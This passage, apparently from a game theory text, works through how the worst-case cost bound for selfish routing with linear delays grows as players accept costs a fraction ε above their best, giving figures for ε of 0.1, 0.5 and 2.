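as long as (1 + ε)μ is below 1. With straight-line delays and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.833/0.633, or about 2.9. Players who put up with costs 10 per cent above their best raise the worst-case total by at most 16 per cent of the earlier bound. The loss grows faster as they become more careless. At ε = 0.5 the bound is 5, and at ε = 2, when players accept three times their lowest cost, the argument gives no bound at all.
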